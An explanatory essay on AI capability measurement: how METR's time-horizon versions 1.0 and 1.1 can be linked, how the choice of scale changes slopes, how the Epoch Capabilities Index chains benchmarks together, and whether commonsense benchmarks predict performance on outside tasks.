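For models released since 2023, METR reports a doubling time of 165 days on version 1.0. Dividing by 1.26 gives 131 days, the doubling time METR reports for version 1.1. The match is partly luck, because METR fitted the two trends to mostly but not entirely the same models. But it shows that the link can account for the whole change in the trend.

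METR describes progress as 20% more rapid under the new version, and this difference compounds. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year with the old doubling time of 165 days and 6.9-fold with the new one of 131 days. If both trends started from the same point, the new version's horizon would be more than twice as long as the old one's after two years.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, treated faster progress as the most relevant news from the revision. It compared tenfold growth a year with METR's older figure of about 3.3-fold. Most of that difference comes from the choice of period. The older figure covers 2019 to 2025, but for models released since 2024, version 1.0 already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The revision shortened that doubling time to 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year.

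METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better and accepts a small change in what it estimates. If METR is right, versions 1.0 and 1.1 do not measure quite the same construct, so their results cannot be equated.

METR also points out that the new doubling time falls within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, though it does so only just. METR acknowledges that this interval is not the right test for comparing the versions, because it allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while nearly half the tasks in version 1.1 are unchanged. With so many tasks in common, two versions that measured the same thing should agree more closely than the interval requires.

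### How much rests on GPT-4

The slope of 1.26 depends heavily on the two releases of GPT-4. The other five models alone give a slope of 1.03, and their horizons rose by about 23% on average, with almost no sign of spreading apart. A cautious reader might conclude that the new version raises the horizons of recent models by roughly a quarter and that its effect on the rest of the scale is largely unknown.

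Other figures from METR suggest that the fall at the bottom extended beyond those two models. METR's comparison of the two software systems includes GPT-4o, which is missing from the table of seven models. Its horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old tasks and software and 5 minutes on the new ones. The line fitted to the seven models predicts 5.7 minutes. The trend since 2024 also became faster, even though it excludes both releases of GPT-4 in the table.

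The pairs also give some reason to doubt that one link fits every developer's models. Among the five recent models, the horizons of OpenAI's two rose by 29% and 55%, and those of Anthropic's three by 7%, 11% and 18%. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI's two models would have the largest gains one time in ten even if the developer made no difference. There is no evidence on whether the link fits open-weight models. METR had measured models from DeepSeek and Qwen before the revision, but the audit described next found no version 1.1 horizon for any of the 35 open-weight models it covers.

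### A second estimate of the slope

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public data behind forecasts of AI progress, also links METR's two versions through seven models and finds a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). With that slope, a doubling time of 165 days becomes 137 rather than 131. Leaving out one model at a time moved the slope between 1.126 and 1.275. If both GPT-4 releases are among the seven, that check would not have revealed the dependence on GPT-4, because whenever one release was left out, the other still constrained the fitted line.

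The gap between 1.206 and 1.26 is well within the uncertainty, but it may have a specific cause. Costa froze his data in August 2026, after METR had corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake tended to lower weak models' 50% horizons and raise strong models'. Correcting it should therefore bring the horizons closer together and reduce the slope.

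The correction could also be large enough to explain the gap. If it raised the horizons of both GPT-4 releases by 12% and lowered those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by 8%, the January slope would fall to 1.21. METR reports reductions of up to 20% for recent models and smaller effects on early ones. This doesn't prove that the correction explains the gap, because Costa may have used a different set of seven models.

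If the statistical correction is the explanation, Costa's slope reflects that correction as well as the new tasks and software, because it links uncorrected old figures to corrected new ones. METR's dashboard presents its version 1.0 figures as the original computations. The label "Time Horizon 1.1" was the same before and after March, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which set of figures an author used.

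### Separating the software from the tasks

When a test maker changes two things at once, the total change in a score can't show how much each contributed. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three models on the new tasks in both. For the three models that took part in both comparisons, there are horizons for every combination:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
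|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

The choice of software made almost no difference on the new tasks, and METR concluded that software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes between versions. This seems right for o3, because the new tasks raised its horizon with either software. The new software lowered o3's horizon on the old tasks and hardly affected it on the new ones.

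The cause of the drop in GPT-4o's horizon is less clear. Changing only the software cut the horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and changing only the tasks cut it by about as much. Making both changes cut it to 5 minutes, so the two effects don't simply add up. Whichever change an analyst counts first will appear to account for most of the drop.

METR also compared the models' success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the surrounding software and its prompts. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference between the two systems.

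Of the other two models in the five-model comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon in Inspect (164 minutes, up from 122) and Opus 4.5 had a shorter one (270 minutes, down from 289). METR found no significant difference in success rates for either model, so even Sonnet 4.5's rise of a third may be mostly chance. A line through all five models has a slope of 1.13, which may mean the new software also widened the gaps between models, but with so few models a slope of 1 is just as plausible.

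The March 2023 release of GPT-4 provides a cleaner comparison because METR tested it on the new tasks with the old software, before the model became unavailable. Its horizon still fell by 35%, and the new software cannot have caused that.

### Models that METR did not test again

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on version 1.0. Some of the other 19 were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others had been far behind the best models when released, so new estimates would hardly have changed the trend at the frontier.

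Skipping such models makes sense for drawing the frontier trend, but including them would have helped link the two versions. For example, a model released in 2025 with a horizon of 20 minutes would help show whether short horizons fell because the models were weak or because they were old.

To keep a trend reaching back to 2019, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as on version 1.0. This method assumes that the three oldest models would have scored the same on version 1.1.

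The fitted line suggests otherwise. If it held that far down the scale, a model with a one-minute horizon on version 1.0 would have a horizon of about 21 seconds on version 1.1. Lower figures for the oldest models would make the whole trend steeper. But the line has no data below 5.4 minutes, and there is good reason not to extend it, since all the added tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, while the horizons of very weak models depend mostly on a separate set of short tasks. The old estimates may therefore be nearly right for GPT-2 and worse for GPT-3.5.

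The agreement at 196 days is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends use the same three estimates for 2019 to 2022. The revision lowered the estimates in the middle of the trend and raised those for the latest models. The best straight line through the combined estimates has the same slope as before but fits slightly less well.

### Changing the scale changes the answer

A slope compares distances between scores, so it depends on the scale used to measure them. On METR's logarithmic scale, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Plotting the seven pairs in plain minutes instead lowers the slope from 1.26 to 1.16.

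Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. They fitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take a person longer are hardly any harder for a model. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

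The flat stretch affects the link between the two versions because the two GPT-4 releases that pull the line down have horizons within it on both. When a model's success rate barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a few extra failures can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%. The November 2023 release's fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect only a small change in performance. If tasks were measured by their difficulty for AI, much of the spreading between the two versions would probably disappear.

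Costa's other comparison, from MMLU to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, gives a more extreme example. He used six models that had taken both tests and calculated the slope on four scales:

| Score scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches both ends of the percentage scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The probit scale does much the same with a different curve.

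A made-up example shows how one set of scores can give such different slopes. Suppose a new test is one unit harder for every model on the logit scale. A model that scored 70% on the old test scores 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 90% scores 77%. The slope is 1 on the logit scale. In percentages, the gap between the models grows from 20 points to 31, a slope of about 1.5. On the logarithmic scale, the slope is 2.

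Measured in percentage points, MMLU-Pro separates models better than MMLU did, because strong models' scores on the older test were bunched near the maximum. On a logit scale, the distances between models are about the same on both tests. An analyst who assumes that a given drop in percentage points means the same loss of ability everywhere will prefer the percentage scale. One who uses item response theory will probably prefer the logit scale, because most of the theory's models are built on it. The six pairs of scores are not enough to decide which scale to use.

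Even a slope of exactly 1 would not make MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores interchangeable, because the two tests would also have to measure the same construct. They don't, since MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required. Costa calls the comparison a stress test rather than an equating study.

### How many shared models a link needs

Costa also estimated that, with six or seven models, the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for an analyst to detect the difference four times out of five. He estimated that detecting a 10% difference equally often would require about 31 shared models for the two METR versions and 23 for MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

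These numbers assume that new models would scatter around the line as much as the existing ones and cover the same range of scores. The range matters because the standard error of a slope is roughly

SE = s / (σ_X √n)

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, σ_X is the spread of the old scores and n is the number of models. Doubling the spread helps as much as testing four times as many models. A few anchor models spaced evenly from weak to strong can therefore be worth more than dozens of similar ones. METR's seven include nothing between 8.5 and 56 minutes.

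METR had tested 33 models on version 1.0 and would have needed to retest nearly all of them to detect a 10% departure. For MMLU-Pro, six models are too few to distinguish a constant shift between the two tests from a moderate change in spread. The logit slope of 0.976 is consistent with a constant shift, but its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa says its 62 models are a selection, not a complete set. His regressions assume the old score has no error, which tends to make slopes too low. His sample-size figures are best taken as a rough guide: a reliable link between versions needs dozens of shared models, or fewer if they are chosen carefully.

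A link between versions can be precise enough to show a trend but too imprecise for a decision about one model. Suppose a company has promised extra safety tests for any model whose horizon reaches 200 minutes on version 1.0, and then switches to version 1.1. On the line fitted to METR's seven January pairs, the equivalent threshold is 276 minutes. But the pairs are so scattered around the line that a model at 200 minutes on the old version could plausibly have a new horizon of 130 to 590 minutes. The company would do better to set the new threshold by looking at which tasks models near it can complete.

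### Keeping later versions comparable

Version 1.1 will also need a successor. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR already called the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. Running the same models on version 1.1 and its successor would allow the results to be compared. The strongest current models will be poor choices for this, because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on version 1.1. Models with horizons of an hour or two would be much better, provided that METR can still run them when the new tasks are ready.

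Developers control most of those models and could let a few evaluation organisations keep using them after withdrawing them from the public. Costa recommends a fixed panel of open-weight models that evaluators test again with every revision. Evaluators can keep using such models indefinitely, but they have trailed the best closed ones, and a conversion between old and new scores based only on them might not work for other models. A panel of both open and closed models would let evaluators check whether one conversion works for both.

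Running the old and new versions side by side for a few months would add pairs of scores at the top of the scale, where linking the two versions matters most. This requires a lot of work, since a METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. It would take less work to run the new tasks with a subset of the old tasks, chosen to cover the full range of difficulty.

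When no model has taken both versions, analysts can still compare results on individual tasks. For example, xAI's Grok 4 has a horizon only on version 1.0, and GPT-5.2 has one only on version 1.1. METR publishes its data for both versions, so an analyst can compare the two models on the 102 unchanged tasks. The tasks and their human times are the same in both sets of runs, though the software may differ.

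Every score should also be labeled with the version and the date it was calculated. METR's dashboard does most of this. It labels the two versions separately and has a dated list of updates that includes the March correction. For tests of agents, the label needs more detail. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that each result should include the versions of the harness and the test environment. They point to graphics processor benchmarks, which record the whole system tested because the same processor can score differently with another driver.

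If none of this was done and the old models are no longer available, some claims are still safe. Readers can rank two models that were tested on the same version under the same protocol, although METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. A trend measured entirely on one version is still valid for that version, and a record of which unchanged tasks a model solved is also still valid.

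Claims about rates and ratios are much less reliable across versions. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was 54 times as long as that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on version 1.0, and 91 times as long on version 1.1. Both versions show that Opus 4.5 can handle far longer tasks than GPT-4, but no one can say which ratio is correct.

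## Can many short-lived tests be joined into one long scale?

Linking two versions of a test requires models that have taken both. Hardly any models are useful for linking tests made several years apart. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and any leading model would get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 quiz about what pronouns refer to. But tests from neighbouring years often share models, so researchers can link each test to the next in a chain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks at once in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index.

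### One curve for every test

Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Solving for the exponent gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

This is the item response formula that Land and Bikel used, without their upper and lower limits and with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. Ho and colleagues used total scores because many benchmarks have no published item-level results. Their method therefore depends on how items are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though no answer had changed.

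The slope determines how wide a range of models a test can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same increase takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to that difficulty, but WeirdML can still separate models much further from it.

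The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models, about seven per model. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. The program did not use release dates or computing power. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

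Scores alone cannot determine the zero or the unit of such a scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 15% difference between those two numbers depends on the choice of zero, so it does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

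### Comparing models that share no test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. The easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and for now the hard test also has a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 73% | 4 |

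The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 0. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, and ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, and ln(0.27 / 0.73) is about −1, so the hard test is one unit above the middle model, at 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, which places it one unit above that test, at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for the old model on the hard test and 98% for the new model on the easy one.

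The new model's place on the scale depends on the assumed slope of the hard test. With a slope of 2, the same scores put the model at 3, and with a slope of 0.5 they put it at 6. Scores from one shared model can't determine which slope is right, but scores from a second could. If the second model scored 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, the slope would have to be about 1.

Slopes also seem harder to estimate than difficulties. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) analysed the answers of about 100 language models to the same mathematics questions in 11 languages. Agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for slope, where 1 means that every language ranks the questions identically. These slopes are for single questions, and a whole benchmark's slope may be steadier.

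### Where the chain is weak

A score near 0% or 100% gives little information about a model's capability. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* treats a test as an instrument whose precision depends on its slope, difficulty and noise, meaning how widely real scores scatter around the curve. In Epoch AI's current model, the typical scatter around an expected score μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ is the scatter at 50%. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve at that point, αμ(1 − μ), gives the uncertainty in capability from one score:

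uncertainty = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

With σ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a score of 50% locates a model to within about 2 index points, but a score of 2% only to within about 7.

A model is useful for linking two tests only if it scores in the middle range on both. In the example above, the tests are 3 units apart, and a model halfway between them would score 82% and 18%. If the tests were 8 units apart, even a model halfway between them would score 98% and 2% and would hardly help to link them. Linking them would require adding a test of intermediate difficulty.

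Faulty items make the problem worse. If the answer key for an easy test is wrong on 3% of the items, a perfect model will score about 97%. The formula then gives it a capability of about 3.5, however strong it is.

The difficulty of a new, very hard test is especially uncertain. Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 score 2% and 3% on it. Solving the formula for both gives a slope of 0.8 and a difficulty of 6.7. If they had instead scored 1% and 4%, the slope would be 2.8 and the difficulty 3.6. On a test of 100 items, the two pairs of scores differ by only one answer per model. If frontier capability starts at 2.5 and grows by 0.55 units a year, a frontier model would reach 50% in more than seven years under the first pair of scores and in about two years under the second.

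Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models' scores on them lie on the flat, lower part of the curve. The data do little to rule out an estimate that is too high, since it still predicts scores near zero, whereas one that is too low predicts successes the models didn't have. Faulty answer keys like FrontierMath's can also make a benchmark seem harder than it is, so the fit has to treat a corrected version as a separate test with its own difficulty. Otherwise, models tested after the correction would seem more capable than equally good models tested before it.

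Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This excludes models whose place on the scale would depend on near-zero or near-perfect scores. But a very strong model may not qualify for the index until there are harder tests.

Two indices built by the same method may not be comparable if too few results link their data. Anthropic has an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, the internal version also includes Epoch AI's public data, but too few results connect the two collections to compare its scores directly with the public ones.

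### Agreement with METR's time horizons

To check the scale, Ho and colleagues tested whether it could predict METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. R-squared, the share of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon that the line explains, was 0.85. The fitted relation, with the horizon in minutes, is

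time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR's own figures at the time were 5.4 and about 138 minutes, so the formula is off by roughly 30% each time, over a range in which horizons grew about 25-fold.

Ho and colleagues then repeated the test using single benchmarks to predict the horizon. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data, and their median R-squared was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

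Part of the index's advantage comes from its coverage. It shared about 26 models with METR's data, roughly twice as many as the benchmarks that scored higher did. R-squared also tends to be larger when models range from very weak to very strong. Still, placing such a wide range of models on one scale is the index's purpose.

The result shows that the two kinds of test largely agree, but not that either measures how useful a model is at work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring, like many of the benchmarks in the index, so a skill that helps only on such problems would raise both measures. Newer models also tend to do better on almost every test, and two measures that both rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common.

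Ho and colleagues also checked the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. The estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 of the 100 cases. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI developers publicise with others of similar age. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised group, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier. Dividing the benchmarks at random often produced a gap as large, so this is not good evidence that developers had optimised for the publicised tests.

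### Old scores change when new data arrive

All the numbers in the index come from one joint fit, so a new result can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. Suppose the middle model in the example takes the hard test again with a better prompt and scores 35% instead of 27%. The test's estimated difficulty falls from 3 to 2.6. The new model's 73% on that test then indicates less capability, so its estimated capability falls from 4 to 3.6.

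Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that scores may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed. For example, OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 on an older Epoch AI page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 142.7 in the Epoch AI table from September 2026. That shift is small, but the distances between models can change much more:

| Model | 2025 paper | September 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
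| o1-mini | 2.16 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 147.1 |

The columns use different units, but the ratio between two steps doesn't depend on the unit. In the paper, the step from o1-mini to o1 was about half as large as the step from o1 to o3. In the September index, it was 1.4 times as large. Some of this difference may come from the settings, because the paper's figures are for high reasoning effort. Also, the 90% interval for o1-mini in September ran from 133.0 to 138.0, so its position was quite uncertain.

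The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 never change, because they define the scale. If new tests showed that GPT-5 was weaker than people had thought, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would rise. For the same reason, Epoch AI reports no uncertainty for these two models, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI has also changed the fitting method, announcing a Bayesian version of the index in November 2026. The older method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, whereas the new one produces many plausible sets. A model's published score is now its average across those sets. An analyst can also compare two models by counting how often one scores higher than the other across the sets, which is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

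A citation of an index score should therefore give its interval and date, for instance "142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7), Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026". As with METR's two versions, both scores in a comparison should come from the same edition, so anyone extending a trend should download the whole current table and recalculate the trend. Differences between scores are easier to interpret than single scores. Epoch AI says that when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

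### Does one number describe one ability?

The main objection to the index is that it assumes a single ability behind every score. If so, a model's capability would predict its results equally well on coding and on photographs, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with predicted ones and found two benchmarks where the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

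Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found a second dimension in benchmark scores, which it named "Claudiness" and which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index score can therefore be good at different things.

The mix of tests has also changed. The oldest benchmark in the 2025 data, LAMBADA from 2016, asks for the last word of a passage. Most of the other early ones are short quizzes about language and common sense. The recent ones include Terminal-Bench and The Agent Company, in which a model carries out office tasks inside a simulated firm. A ten-point gain near the bottom of the scale therefore mostly reflects better quiz answers, while one near the top mostly reflects success at harder mathematics and longer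 work with tools. Epoch AI says the two gains should in theory be equally impressive, but that depends on whether the quizzes and the agent tasks measure the same ability.

This matters for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived a few months later. If their training helped mainly with mathematics and code, a scale whose upper part consists largely of tests in those subjects would register the gains as faster growth in general capability. The method for detecting a change of pace also falsely detected one in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

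Such claims also assume a particular shape for the curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fit about as well, with an R-squared of 0.868 against 0.864. We therefore can't tell from the scores which shape is right, although the distances between models depend on it.

### Epoch AI's defence and two alternatives

Ho and colleagues say that models don't really have only one ability, and that they assumed so to see how far the simplest method would go. The method predicted most benchmarks fairly well, with an average R-squared of 0.81 on those with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. That difference would probably be bigger if mathematics and coding were largely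 separate abilities.

High correlations can also have another cause. Among children aged five to fifteen, running speed and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate strongly although neither depends much on the other. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size affects test scores in the same way. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a common factor extracted statistically from their scores may reflect little more than their size.

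Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model that separates a language model's size from its capabilities. It assumes that size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect test scores, and that the scores also contain measurement error. Ordinary factor models leave out size, while methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, leave out measurement error. Kearns fitted all three kinds to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. After accounting for complexity, the structured model fitted the scores better than the factor models, and it did not produce the dominant factor that had mostly reflected size. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

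These results weaken the argument from correlations, but the structured model can't easily replace the Epoch Capabilities Index. The structured model requires each model's size as an input, and the developers of the leading closed models rarely publish that. Size also explains less about reasoning models, since the same model can score much higher when it reasons for longer. Kearns compared the structured model with other statistical methods but didn't compare it with the index.

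*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, keeps Epoch AI's approach but gives each model four abilities. Fitting the model grouped the benchmarks into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older quizzes. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. But the data included human groups, and people tend to do well on abstract puzzles and badly on specialist science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. No single scale can represent both patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra abilities would help with AI models alone.

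Estimating four abilities also requires far more data than estimating one. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit disagreed about what the four abilities were. The analysts had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The benchmarks most typical of the quiz ability had no results from any model released after mid-2024, so current models' scores on that ability came mostly from the assumptions. Running the old quizzes on a few current models would help fill this gap at little cost.

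Epoch AI has responded by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the method keeps each test's difficulty and slope from a general fit and recalculates each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with 160 overall. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model could become much better at hacking with hardly any change in its general score. For the cybersecurity index, Epoch AI had to add 34 tests and make a new joint fit.

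The separate indices show which models are unusually good at coding, but not whether coding has improved faster than mathematics. If every new model improved twice as fast on coding tests as on the others, the general fit would give the coding tests steeper slopes, and the coding index would still rise at about the same pace as the general one. To compare progress in the two fields, an analyst has to look at the individual tests.

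## Do test scores predict performance on other tasks?

A company that wants a model to process insurance claims can rarely try every candidate on its own claims, so it looks at published scores and assumes the higher-scoring model will also process its claims better. The agreement between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons gives this assumption some support, but only for two very broad measures and for models that range from very weak to very strong. The evidence is much more mixed for single tests and for models closer in ability.

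### How to check a test against outside tasks

To find out whether a test has criterion validity, an evaluator picks outside tasks that should require the same ability and gives them to the models that took the test. The evaluator has to pick the tasks before seeing any results, because some correlations can appear by chance. With eight tests and eight outside tasks, about three of the 64 pairs would show a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% level even if no test predicted anything.

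The simplest measure is the rank correlation between test scores and task performance. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. A high value may only mean that stronger models do better at everything. The evaluator can therefore estimate how much of each ranking follows from the models' size and their scores on unrelated tests, subtract that part, and correlate what remains. This partial correlation helps assess the test's incremental validity, which is how much it adds to what people could have predicted without it.

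The evaluator can also fit a formula on some models and use it to predict the scores of others. Models from one family share training data and methods, so one model's scores are easy to predict from the others'. Leaving out a whole family at a time when fitting the formula better shows how well it would predict the scores of a new developer's model.

### Four commonsense tests and their revisions

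In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) applied these methods to four tests of common sense. They ran 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. The tests were WinoGrande, the quiz about pronouns; HellaSwag, about how everyday scenes are likely to continue; Social IQA, about people's motives and reactions; and Physical IQA, about the use of objects.

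Each test also has a revised form. GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQA omit problematic items, while WinoWhat and a new version of Physical IQA contain paraphrased items. Three tests, covering grammar, science, and mathematics and logic, served as controls for general capability.

Most revisions hardly changed the ranking of the models, but WinoWhat agreed less well with WinoGrande and with the other tests. The revisions did not predict the eight outside tasks better than the originals did. For most pairs of original and revision, the difference between their correlations with a task could have been due to chance. The clearest difference favoured the original WinoGrande, which correlated at 0.883 with False Beliefs, a task about characters who are mistaken about something. WinoWhat, a revision led by Gevers, one of the study's own authors, correlated with that task at only 0.351.

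None of the commonsense tests predicted performance well across the eight outside tasks. Their average correlations with the tasks ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for Physical IQA. A model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the second ranking had been random. Typically, at most one model ranked in the top three on both a test and a task.

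Gevers and Daelemans then predicted each family from the other five. They compared a formula that used only model size and the control tests with formulas that also used commonsense scores. They scored results by both accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

| Outside task | What it tests | Items | Did formulas with commonsense scores predict unseen families? |
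|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | Reasoning about mistaken beliefs | 192 | Yes, on both measures |
| TRIP | Following a series of physical events | 100 | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Modestly, on both measures |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | 121 | Only by macro-F1 |
| Indirect Requests | Requests that a speaker only hints at | 64 | Only by macro-F1 |
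| TimeDial | Timing of events in a dialogue | 60 | By accuracy, the only measure that applies |
| SARC7 | Kinds of sarcasm | 100 | No |
| CEI | Speakers' feelings and attitudes | 31 | No |

For TRIP, the best formula with commonsense scores explained 45% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 4% for the formula without them. For False Beliefs, adding the scores raised R-squared from −0.28 to 0.48. A negative value means the formula did worse than predicting the average score for every model, so much of that gain reflects how badly the simpler formula did. Accuracy on the sarcasm task correlated with most of the commonsense tests, yet no formula could predict it for a new family, which shows why the check on unseen families is useful.

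No correlation remained significant after Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and the control tests, and corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the relations are absent. Distinguishing six families takes five variables, and size and the control scores add at least two more. With 23 models and seven control variables, a single partial correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, and correcting for dozens of comparisons raises that threshold considerably.

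The two results may also differ because the partial correlations remove all differences between families, including those that help with prediction. OPT and Pythia, for example, date from 2022 and 2023 and are weak for their size. A commonsense score can reflect the weakness of a whole family, which helps predict how its members will do on another task.

The study also gives little reason to trust the labels on the tests. If Social IQA measured social reasoning in particular, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones. But across all the tests, pairs that matched in subject correlated less strongly than pairs that did not.

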